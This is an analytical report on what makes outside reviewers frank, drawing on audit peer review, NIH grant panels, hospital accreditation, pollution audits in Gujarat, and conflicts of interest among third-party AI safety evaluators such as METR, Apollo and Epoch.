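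In a survey by Woodlock and Claypool (2001), which Hilary and Lennox cite, only 28 percent of audit committees had examined peer review opinions before choosing an auditor. Some clients may therefore have moved because firms with good opinions advertised them. This would have given firms a reason to seek a good opinion, either by improving their audits or by choosing a sympathetic reviewer.

Reviews could be lenient and still improve the firms' work. Deis and Giroux (1992) studied small firms that audited Texas school districts, where a state agency also checked the audits. They concluded that firms with peer reviews did better audits. Krishnan and Schauer (2000) found that clients of reviewed firms complied more fully with accounting rules, but O'Keefe, King and Gaver (1994) had found no significant link between reviews and violations. Much of this research compares firms that joined the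 programme with firms that didn't. Careful firms may have been more willing to join, and would have done better audits even without reviews.

### Were the public inspectors better?

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others every three years. Its inspectors do not work for other audit firms or depend on the firm they inspect for future review work. Ragothaman (2012) compared reports and concluded that the inspectors were "tougher" than peer reviewers, finding more weaknesses in how firms performed audits and maintained their independence. But Löhlein cautions that this result changes entirely depending on which peer reviews are compared.

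Independent inspectors may also know less. Glover, Prawitt and Taylor (2009) found cases in which inspectors had overlooked the riskiest part of an audit or drawn a wrong conclusion, because the matter was complex or they lacked experience in that field. Houston and Stefaniak (2013) surveyed partners at large audit firms, most of whom thought that inspectors understood the firms' methods less well than internal reviewers did. The finding that local peers could be harsher than inspectors suggests a similar problem, if the peers noticed real faults that the inspectors later missed.

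Audit firms have an interest in calling their inspectors incompetent, but in a survey by Newman and Oliverio (2010), they generally considered the inspectors knowledgeable, competent and fair. Complaints came especially from firms where inspectors had found deficiencies. Blankley, Kerr and Wiggins (2012) examined firms' responses to inspection reports and found that most firms with deficient audits disagreed with the findings.

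By contrast, none of the peer review letters that Hilary and Lennox read disputed the reviewer's findings. The reviewers may have understood the work well enough to leave firms no grounds for objection, or they may have written down only what the firms would accept. Managers at Peach Bottom repeatedly objected to what INPO's reviewers told them, so a lack of disagreement does not necessarily mean that a review is accurate.

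The change of system also left the public without an overall opinion on each firm's quality controls, which peer reviewers had published. The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of those controls only if the firm fails to correct them within a year. Löhlein reports that Lennox and Pittman found no significant relationship between inspection reports and the number of clients that firms gained or lost. The lack of a clear grade seems a better explanation than the three-year gap between inspections of smaller firms, which has also been suggested, because clients had responded to peer reviews that were just as far apart. Inspections may still improve audits, since a firm has a year to correct faults in its controls before the public learns of them.

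Anantharaman found that firms inspected later tended to receive PCAOB reports more favourable than their peer reviews. These firms may have learned what inspectors wanted and corrected their work in advance, or the inspectors may have begun with the firms that worried them most. But the inspectors may also have become more lenient over time, so a public inspector needs outside checks too, even though it has no reason to fear a review by the firms it inspects.

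In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not qualify for the special procedure Congress uses for such bills. Supporters of the change thought the PCAOB was expensive and duplicated the SEC, while opponents feared losing experienced inspectors. Under the bill, the SEC would have inspected audit firms, so the firms would not have gone back to reviewing one another. American firms whose clients are all private companies still undergo peer review under the AICPA.

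## Whether outsiders, rivals or different payment bring franker findings

Critics and defenders of industry peer review both judge reviewers mainly by their background. A third position is that background matters less than who chooses the reviewers, pays them and checks their work. On this view, an outsider may write a lenient report if the organisation under review hires him and nobody checks his findings, while a peer may write a frank one if someone else appoints him, pays him and sometimes repeats his measurements.

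Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that the first arrangement is widespread. Outside auditors check company accounts, food, timber and carbon offsets, and in all these markets the auditor is "chosen by, paid by, and reports to the audited firm". American audit firms usually reviewed one another on the same terms. INPO is a mixed case, since it picks its own reviewers but depends on dues from the utilities they review.

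If the third position is right, reviewers with ties should do little harm when the people they review have no power over them, and outsiders should be no franker than peers when the host does have power over its reviewers.

### What ties cost and what they bring

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of its research money on the advice of committees of working scientists. Applicants can suggest a committee and usually get it, but they don't appoint or pay its members. Many reviewers know the applicants' work because they do similar research. A reviewer who supports such an application may be favouring their own field, or may see merit that a stranger would miss. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found a way to separate these two effects.

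She set out the reasoning in a 2013 draft of the study, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013). A committee gains *Q* from funding a project of quality *Q*, and *U* from using the money elsewhere. A reviewer from another field wants what the committee wants, so he recommends a project if he expects *Q* to be greater than *U*. A reviewer from the same field gets an extra personal benefit, *B*, if the committee funds the project. He therefore recommends it if he expects

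*Q* > *U* − *B*.

He sets a lower bar, but he also has a better idea of what *Q* is.

As a made-up example, suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, *U* is 60, and the connected reviewer can see *Q* exactly. If *B* is 10, he recommends every project above 50. Even knowing this, the committee should follow his advice, because the projects he recommends have an average quality of 75. Without advice it would fund nothing, since the average project has a quality of only 50. The committee should ignore him only if *B* is more than 40, because the average quality of the projects he recommends would then be below 60.

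To find out which effect was stronger in practice, Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more often, so a simple comparison would have confused connections with merit. The committees have both temporary members and permanent ones, who serve for four years and have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. According to the online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, applicants cited by one or two reviewers were of similar quality whether those reviewers were permanent or temporary.

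Li also had to measure the quality of projects that the NIH rejected. Scientists who apply for its large grants have often nearly finished the research, and publish it even if they don't get the money. So she matched application titles to papers by the same scientists, and counted citations to papers that came out too soon for a grant to have affected them.

In the draft, each additional permanent member with a connection raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as if the application had been a quarter of a standard deviation better. Connected reviewers favoured their own field, but they were also better at telling good applications from bad ones within it. Li estimated that if the NIH had ignored these connections, losing both the favouritism and the knowledge, the research it funded would have been 2 to 3 percent worse, measured by later citations and publications.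 In the published article, Li concludes a little more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

The result weakens the case for automatically excluding reviewers with ties. It also fits Anantharaman's finding that audit reviewers with earlier relationships were more lenient, while those who knew the industry were less lenient. But it is weaker evidence about safety review. NIH committees share out a limited budget, so a reviewer who pushes a friend's weak project takes money from other applicants, and colleagues who prefer those applicants have reason to object. When a team is lenient with a nuclear plant, nobody in the room immediately loses anything.

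Citations are also a poor way to detect a shared blind spot. If most scientists in a field hold the same mistaken belief, they will cite work that relies on it, and reviewers who fund that work will appear to have chosen well.

Li's estimate also leaves out people who, because of bias, don't apply or submit weaker applications. She told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution might never enter a field that looked clubby. In an interview for Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, she also suggested that a researcher who expects an unfair hearing will put less effort into her work. Leniency could do similar unmeasured harm to safety. A manager who expects lenient reviewers has less reason to repair things before they come, so the plant would be in worse condition even if the reviews turned out to be accurate.

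### Outsiders in the hospitals

American hospitals must meet federal safety requirements to receive payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. In the early 2000s, most did so by satisfying the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Healthcare Organizations, a private body that associations of doctors and hospitals had founded in 1951. Hospitals paid for its inspections. The commission used its own surveyors, so this was not peer review as nuclear operators practise it, but its links to the industry raised similar suspicions.

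The federal agency that runs Medicare checked the Joint Commission's hospital inspections by sending state inspectors to a sample of the same hospitals within 60 days. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) analysed the results for 500 hospitals between 2000 and 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had reported nothing comparable at 123 of them.

| Type of serious deficiency | State inspectors found | Joint Commission missed |
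|---|---|---|
| Buildings, including fire safety | 107 | 87 (81%) |
| Nursing | 17 | 10 |
| Infection control | 15 | 9 |
| Patients' rights | 10 | 9 |
| Medical staff | 10 | 1 |
| Other aspects of care and management | 82 | 51 |
| Total | 241 | 167 (69%) |

The Joint Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, told American Medical News (2004) that the most important fact was that state inspectors had found these hospitals compliant with 98 percent of the requirements. That is consistent with GAO's figures. The inspectors checked 22 requirements at each of 500 hospitals, 11,000 checks in all, and found 241 failures, or about 2 percent. But almost a third of the hospitals had at least one failure, and a hospital that cannot sterilise its instruments puts patients at risk even if it meets the other 21 requirements.

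The Joint Commission had a better objection, that GAO had counted only the deficiencies the commission's surveyors missed and not the ones they found. In a hypothetical group of hospitals with 100 serious deficiencies, the Joint Commission finds 95, and the hospitals correct them before state inspectors arrive and find the other five. By GAO's method, the Joint Commission missed 100 percent of the deficiencies, although it actually missed 5 percent.

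GAO replied that it had never set out to assess the Joint Commission's overall performance, and that the deficiencies only the states found showed why the government needed to oversee it. Pairs of experts from the Medicare agency had also compared the two sets of findings and considered whether each deficiency was already present when the Joint Commission visited. The 167 missed deficiencies were therefore probably real, but the 69 percent overstates how much the Joint Commission missed overall. The sample was also incomplete, since the Medicare agency got usable results for only 112 of the 235 hospitals it selected in 2002.

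The outsiders were also inconsistent. Inspectors in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45 percent of the hospitals they visited. In Florida and New York the figure was below 10 percent, and in Louisiana it was zero. Hospitals probably do not differ that much between states, so some public inspectors must have been missing problems too, or others were calling minor problems serious.

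The results for fire safety suggest that the Joint Commission's methods were more to blame than friendship. State agencies generally inspected fire safety separately, whereas the Joint Commission relied on a tour, general observation and the hospital's self-assessment. At one Alabama hospital, its surveyors failed to report that several exits had no emergency lighting and that nobody had inspected the fire alarms that year. A surveyor with a checklist could have found both faults, even if he was friendly with the hospital's managers.

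The missed deficiencies in patient care are harder to explain this way. At a Texas hospital, state inspectors found nurses giving treatment outside accepted standards, which a surveyor with a clinical background should recognise. Yet the Joint Commission identified nine of the ten serious problems with medical staff, where inside knowledge might help most. These numbers are too small to support strong conclusions, and GAO had no evidence on whether any surveyor saw a problem and chose not to report it.

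Surveyors may have been stricter in one trial because their own employer was watching them. Before introducing a new inspection method in 2004, the Joint Commission tried it at 18 hospitals and sent an observer from its head office with each surveyor. Five of the 18 received one of the two worst results, compared with only 13 of 1,524 hospitals under the old method in 2003. The Joint Commission credited the new method, while GAO thought the observers might have influenced the surveyors. The hospitals were also not a random sample, so the trial cannot show which explanation is right.

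The government's own check on the Joint Commission was weak. To assess an accrediting body, the Medicare agency took the number of sampled hospitals where state inspectors had found serious deficiencies, subtracted the number where the accreditor had found them, and divided by the total sampled. A result of 20 percent or more put an accreditor's authority at risk. The Joint Commission's result over the three years was (157 − 34) ÷ 500, or about 25 percent, but Congress had written its role into law, so the agency could only recommend improvements. The measure was also poor. GAO pointed out that if state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 14 of 79 hospitals and an accreditor missed every one, it would still pass, at 18 percent.

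Representative Pete Stark, who had asked for GAO's investigation, backed a bill to give CMS real authority over the Joint Commission. He said in Relias Media's *Bill would increase CMS' authority over JCAHO* that inspections should protect patients "rather than the interests of the hospitals and their physician providers". The Joint Commission objected strongly to GAO's statistics but not to the change in authority. Congress ended the commission's special status in 2008.

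### Rivals

Rivals are sometimes harsher reviewers, but not always. Hilary and Lennox found that audit firms were harsher when they reviewed a competitor. At the NIH, Li found that scientists in the same field on average marked one another up, even though they compete for money and recognition. People in the same trade are often both rivals and colleagues, and it is hard to predict whether rivalry or fellow feeling will be stronger.

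Governments that are openly hostile to each other provide a clearer test. At the United Nations Human Rights Council, every country periodically has its human rights record reviewed by other governments, which make public recommendations. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2022), Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun found that governments in these reviews criticised their adversaries on sensitive subjects that could threaten a regime's power, and raised safer subjects with their friends.

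A friendly government reviewing another country might recommend better schools and not mention political prisoners. Its report could be entirely true and still mislead anyone who read nothing else. A hostile government might describe the prisoners accurately but not mention that their number had halved. Rivals are more likely to raise damaging facts, which is useful if friends leave them out, but the harsher account isn't necessarily more accurate overall. Criticism from a friend and praise from an adversary are more persuasive, because each goes against what the speaker would like to say.

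Rivalry can be more constructive when both sides answer to the same owner. The Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories both design American nuclear weapons, and the government created Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos. Because the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, it relies heavily on experts to judge whether its weapons still work, and the two laboratories review each other's assessments. A National Academies committee concluded in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) that this peer review was healthy, but it worried that the laboratories no longer competed to design weapons as they once had.

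This is surprising if reciprocity is the main danger, since two laboratories that keep reviewing each other have many chances to trade favours. But they are unusual rivals because the government pays for both, wants to know if a weapon is faulty, and can insist that each give the other access to its secrets. Neither can dismiss the other and hire a gentler reviewer. The case therefore supports the third position at least as well as it supports the use of rivals. The evidence is also a favourable judgment of the review process rather than a count of faults found and missed. Without full-scale tests, nobody can directly check whether the reviewers are right, and a mistaken assumption shared by both laboratories could go undetected for a long time.

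### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence that payment matters comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor to the state's pollution regulator. The auditors in the experiment worked for specialist private firms and had no factories of their own to be inspected in return. They visited a factory for about a day in each of three seasons and measured what came out of its chimneys and drains.

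The existing rules required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and renew their certificates every two years. No audit firm could serve a factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factory owners all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

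Duflo and her co-authors worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, which they selected at random in 2009. The other half carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept him.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever he reported.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges were not allowed to audit such factories themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
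4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees for each audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. This let the researchers compare both groups of auditors' readings, including those for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, with independent measurements.

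| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings by the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the law. The reform cut such false readings by about 80 percent.

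Some of the false readings made factories look worse than they were. The colleges found more very clean chimneys than the auditors did, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure. Many of these auditors therefore seem to have reported on pollution they never measured, rather than softening real findings.

The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest people. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central fund was paying them. They had no ties of profession or reciprocity with the factories under either system, but that had not made them frank. They became much franker when the factory could no longer choose them or withhold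 their pay and someone was checking their readings.

### Which part of the reform mattered

Every factory in the reformed group got all the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Some were unlikely to work alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that if factories had still been able to choose their auditors, auditors would have wanted a reputation for leniency even with occasional checks. If the fund had paid more without any checks, auditors could have kept the money and made up the readings as before. They cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonable chance of an audit.

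Some separate evidence suggests that the bonuses had an effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonuses began. Nothing similar happened in the other group. But the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have contributed.

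But the bonuses were too small to explain the auditors' honesty by themselves. The researchers estimated that taking proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory than not taking them. The best and worst pay differed by only 17,500 rupees. On these averages, an auditor who cared only about that year's income would still have made more money by inventing his figures. Some auditors probably feared that the regulator would disqualify them or that the researchers would not hire them again. A few may have preferred to do the job properly once someone was willing to pay for it.

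The experiment also bears on collegial capture. Duflo and colleagues mention Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein's argument that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. If that were true of Gujarat's auditors, better incentives should have made little difference. But these auditors spent only three days a year at a factory. A reviewer who has worked in an industry for 20 years and has friends at the plant he is reviewing may be harder to influence with a bonus.

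### What the factories did next

Factories in the reformed group reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. The regulator's use of penalties explains this fairly well. It threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70 percent of the time when its own inspectors found a factory polluting at more than ten times the limit, but under 10 percent of the time when a factory was less than 50 percent over. Honest reports changed what factories did when they led to a serious penalty, but INPO's frank reports on Peach Bottom were not backed by the threat of one.

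The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly through better health, though they warned that both figures rest on strong assumptions. About 30 percent of factories in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and some of the dirtiest may have been among them. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories might have started bribing the people who repeated the measurements. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from an organisation that helped fund the study, notes that the regulator took part from the beginning and that the findings led to clear recommendations for better auditing. This suggests that officials found the reform practical, but the experiment would need to be repeated in another industry to show how widely the result applies.

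Research on credit rating agencies suggests that the problem extends beyond Gujarat. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The two teams presumably had similar training, so their different roles are a more likely explanation than a difference in knowledge.

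Pollution is unusually easy to check, since a second person can put an instrument in the same chimney ten days later. When findings depend on judgment, paying reviewers to match each other would encourage each to write what they expected the other to write. A review body could still choose the reviewers, pay them from a common fund and send a second team to some sites, but it would have to read both reports and work out why they differed.

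Random assignment is also harder when reviewers need a long time to understand the work they review. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor who has to learn a company's books should stay for more than one year, so that the effort is not wasted. The longer stay would give the auditor time to learn where the problems are, but also to form friendships with the people responsible for them.

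## How closely AI safety reviewers are connected

A handful of small organisations do most of the outside safety reviewing for the companies that build the most advanced AI, so anyone who wanted to assign reviewers at random would have few people to choose from. Some of these organisations' staff used to work for the companies they review, and some share an office with those companies' employees or are friends with them.

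### Who could do the reviewing

The nearest equivalent of a visiting nuclear engineer would be a safety researcher from a rival developer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried something similar in 2025 by testing each other's public models. But AI developers, unlike most nuclear operators, have trade secrets to guard. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes both companies' fear that even outside evaluators might pass proprietary information to rivals. They are therefore unlikely to open their systems to a rival's staff.

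AI developers have turned to third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test their models or examine their safety claims. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a non-profit that studies AI agents, and also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered these partners credible but thought the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. None of the four is large compared with the companies they examine; METR, for example, lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership.

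Governments can employ reviewers who have no AI products to sell, but American reviewers have few resources. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a federal centre with $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre lost one director within days and the next within months, and it stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear this arrangement will mute findings the industry dislikes, while others think it could bring the centre more money.

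University researchers could bring different training, but they also need funding. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay evaluators. People without inside access can still examine what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' public plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. Such a review can show that a promise is vague, but not whether the company keeps it.

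One detailed count from 2025 estimated that about 600 people worked full-time in technical AI safety and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its compiler listed 70 technical organisations and 49 others, estimated the staff of each mainly from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and called the final figures intuitive guesses. The total may be too low, because it leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time and the compiler had already raised the estimates for earlier years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats the film *The AI Doc*'s figures of fewer than 200 people focused specifically on AI safety and more than 20,000 working on artificial general intelligence. The two counts evidently define safety work differently.

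Neither figure is a count of possible reviewers. Many of the 600 do research that has little to do with checking a company's safeguards, and some work for the developers. By comparison, INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, more than the estimated size of the entire technical field.

### What a small pool does to reciprocity

Suppose that every year a central body picks a reviewer for each developer at random from among the other developers. A company that has just reviewed a rival wants to know how likely that rival is to review it next. If there are *n* companies, any of the other *n* − 1 could be picked, so the chance is 1 in *n* − 1. The chance that it happens at least once in the next *k* rounds is

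1 − ((*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1))^*k*.

| Companies in the pool | Chance in the next round | Chance at least once in four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 developers | 1 in 4 (25%) | 68% |
| 12 developers | 1 in 11 (9%) | 32% |
| 60 operators | 1 in 59 (2%) | 7% |

Twelve is the number of companies whose plans Stelling and colleagues assessed, so even counting all of them would leave a small pool.

In the earlier invented example, the reviewer had $1m to gain from reporting a fault and $5m to lose from retaliation, so he kept quiet whenever the chance of retaliation was above 20 percent. Suppose the only possible retaliation is a harsh review in the next round, and the other company is sure to give one if it gets the chance. Reporting would then cost him an expected $1.25m among five developers but only about $85,000 among sixty operators. He would stay silent in a pool of five but report in a pool of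 seven or more. A larger pool gives less protection against indirect retaliation than against direct retaliation.

Developers do not review METR or Apollo in return, so these evaluators need not fear a harsh review in retaliation. But there are few developers, so each one's goodwill matters more. An evaluator that falls out with one of five developers loses access to a fifth of the companies it wants to study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected some of its judgment calls. Developers depend on evaluators too, since a company that drove METR away would struggle to find an equally respected replacement.

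Companies also have more say over who reviews them than they would if reviewers were chosen at random. In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), so it could reject someone with a reputation for harshness.

The pool of reviewers may shrink further. Reuters reported that developers and evaluators had discussed a rule to stop evaluators working inside two developers at once. METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR would have to give up one agreement. If it applied to individuals, METR would have to divide its small staff between the two companies. The rule would protect trade secrets but make it harder for reviewers to compare one company's safeguards with another's.

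### Job moves

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives three examples of evaluators with career ties to developers. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, where he worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI credited him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o behaved in conversations about mental health. The third evaluator, whom Bak-Coleman does not name, was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping METR to assess the company.

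Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that any of these reviewers softened a finding. Audit reviewers who knew a firm's industry tended to be less lenient, and someone who has worked at OpenAI may similarly know which of its claims to question. The job talks with Anthropic are more worrying than a past job because the evaluator still had something to gain from the company. But the public knows about the talks because METR disclosed them alongside its assessment.

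His main target is AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, a group of twelve organisations, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. All three people could truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover a recent job or a pending offer, but evaluators filling in the checklist would have to think of these unprompted.

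People also move from evaluators to developers. Tomek Korbak of the UK's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research led *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper on checking AI models by reading their written reasoning, and both later worked at OpenAI. Their co-authors on the paper included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR, so it also connected several possible reviewers with the companies they might review.

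Neither man's story fits the idea that working for a developer makes people loyal to it. OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026 and told CNBC that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. They believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote publicly that former colleagues were afraid to speak and that he worried OpenAI would cut corners on safety.

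Others have moved among evaluators, developers and funders. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mentions Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, and now runs Guidelight, an evaluation organisation. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani's roles connect two evaluators, which might make METR slower to criticise Transluce's methods but gives it no obvious reason to go easy on OpenAI.

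### Promises not to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements and released former employees from them.

A former employee who had signed and then joined an evaluator would have had a direct financial reason to avoid publishing harsh findings about OpenAI. Some critics were most troubled that people had signed and then moved into policy or leadership posts without disclosing it. Others replied that many signers may have forgotten the promise or been prepared to ignore it, and that a court might not have upheld it. Even if they were right, readers of a report on OpenAI would have wanted to know that an author had made such a promise. A checklist that covers only current employment would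 not have prompted the author to tell them.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no money from developers for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and relies mainly on donations. Apollo, by contrast, generally charges a market rate to the organisations it works for. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) adds that Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned.

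Apollo's fees make its relationship with clients plain, but a client that dislikes a report can hire another evaluator, just as audit firms tended to switch reviewers after a bad peer review. METR avoids this problem, but developers still give it large amounts of free access to their models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Companies were already giving it computing credits when *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* appeared. A developer could withdraw this help and make METR's work harder without breaking any promise to pay. Neither arrangement resembles the central fund in Gujarat, which paid auditors regardless of what they reported.

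METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It can better afford to refuse such gifts than it once could, since METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

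Evaluators also share donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences have both supported METR and Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress. Epoch's largest listed donor by far is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose grants since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, based on the figures in Epoch AI's *Funders*. Donors who want to reduce the dangers of AI have little reason to want gentle reports on developers. But they may keep funding people who worry about the same dangers, which could leave other dangers unexamined.

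Some people at the funders have had personal ties to developers. When Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy, it required staff who investigated grants to list partners, close friends and former employers who might create a conflict of interest, and to update the list every year. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, cited his marriage to the president of a major AI company as a reason to clarify his role in Open Philanthropy's funding decisions.

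Commercial links can be harder to manage than donations. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly to evaluate it, and Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose far more than the evaluation fee if it wrote a damaging report. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers not to use evaluators with whom they do other significant business, a condition the Accenture arrangement appears not to meet.

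Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire is partly owned by OpenAI's main rival. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The investment could give Goodfire a reason to be hard on OpenAI rather than easy on it, but readers would want to know about it in either case.

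### The FrontierMath funding

The best-documented case of late disclosure concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch announced in November 2024 as a test for AI models. On 20 December, OpenAI introduced its o3 model and reported that it had solved just over 25 percent of the problems, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the test.

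A contractor on FrontierMath complained in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been properly informed of the funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that, by this account, more than 60 mathematicians had not been told.

Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in a public statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI introduced o3. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not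 know. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Epoch changed a score to please OpenAI. But for a month, people who thought the test was independent could not know that OpenAI, one of the companies it would rank, owned the questions. Epoch had accepted a contract that let OpenAI decide when the public could be told, and a safety evaluator short of money could accept a similar contract without meaning to mislead anyone.

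Epoch promised to disclose such arrangements in future, and its website now lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026. Epoch also says it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

### Friends and shared offices

METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and answers the title's question with a flat no. Gyges points out that the accounting profession would generally consider an auditor conflicted if he had lived with or dated the people he was auditing. METR's statement does not say that its reviewers had done either. "Strong social ties" could mean a marriage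 or a weekly lunch, and a marriage would be a much more serious conflict.

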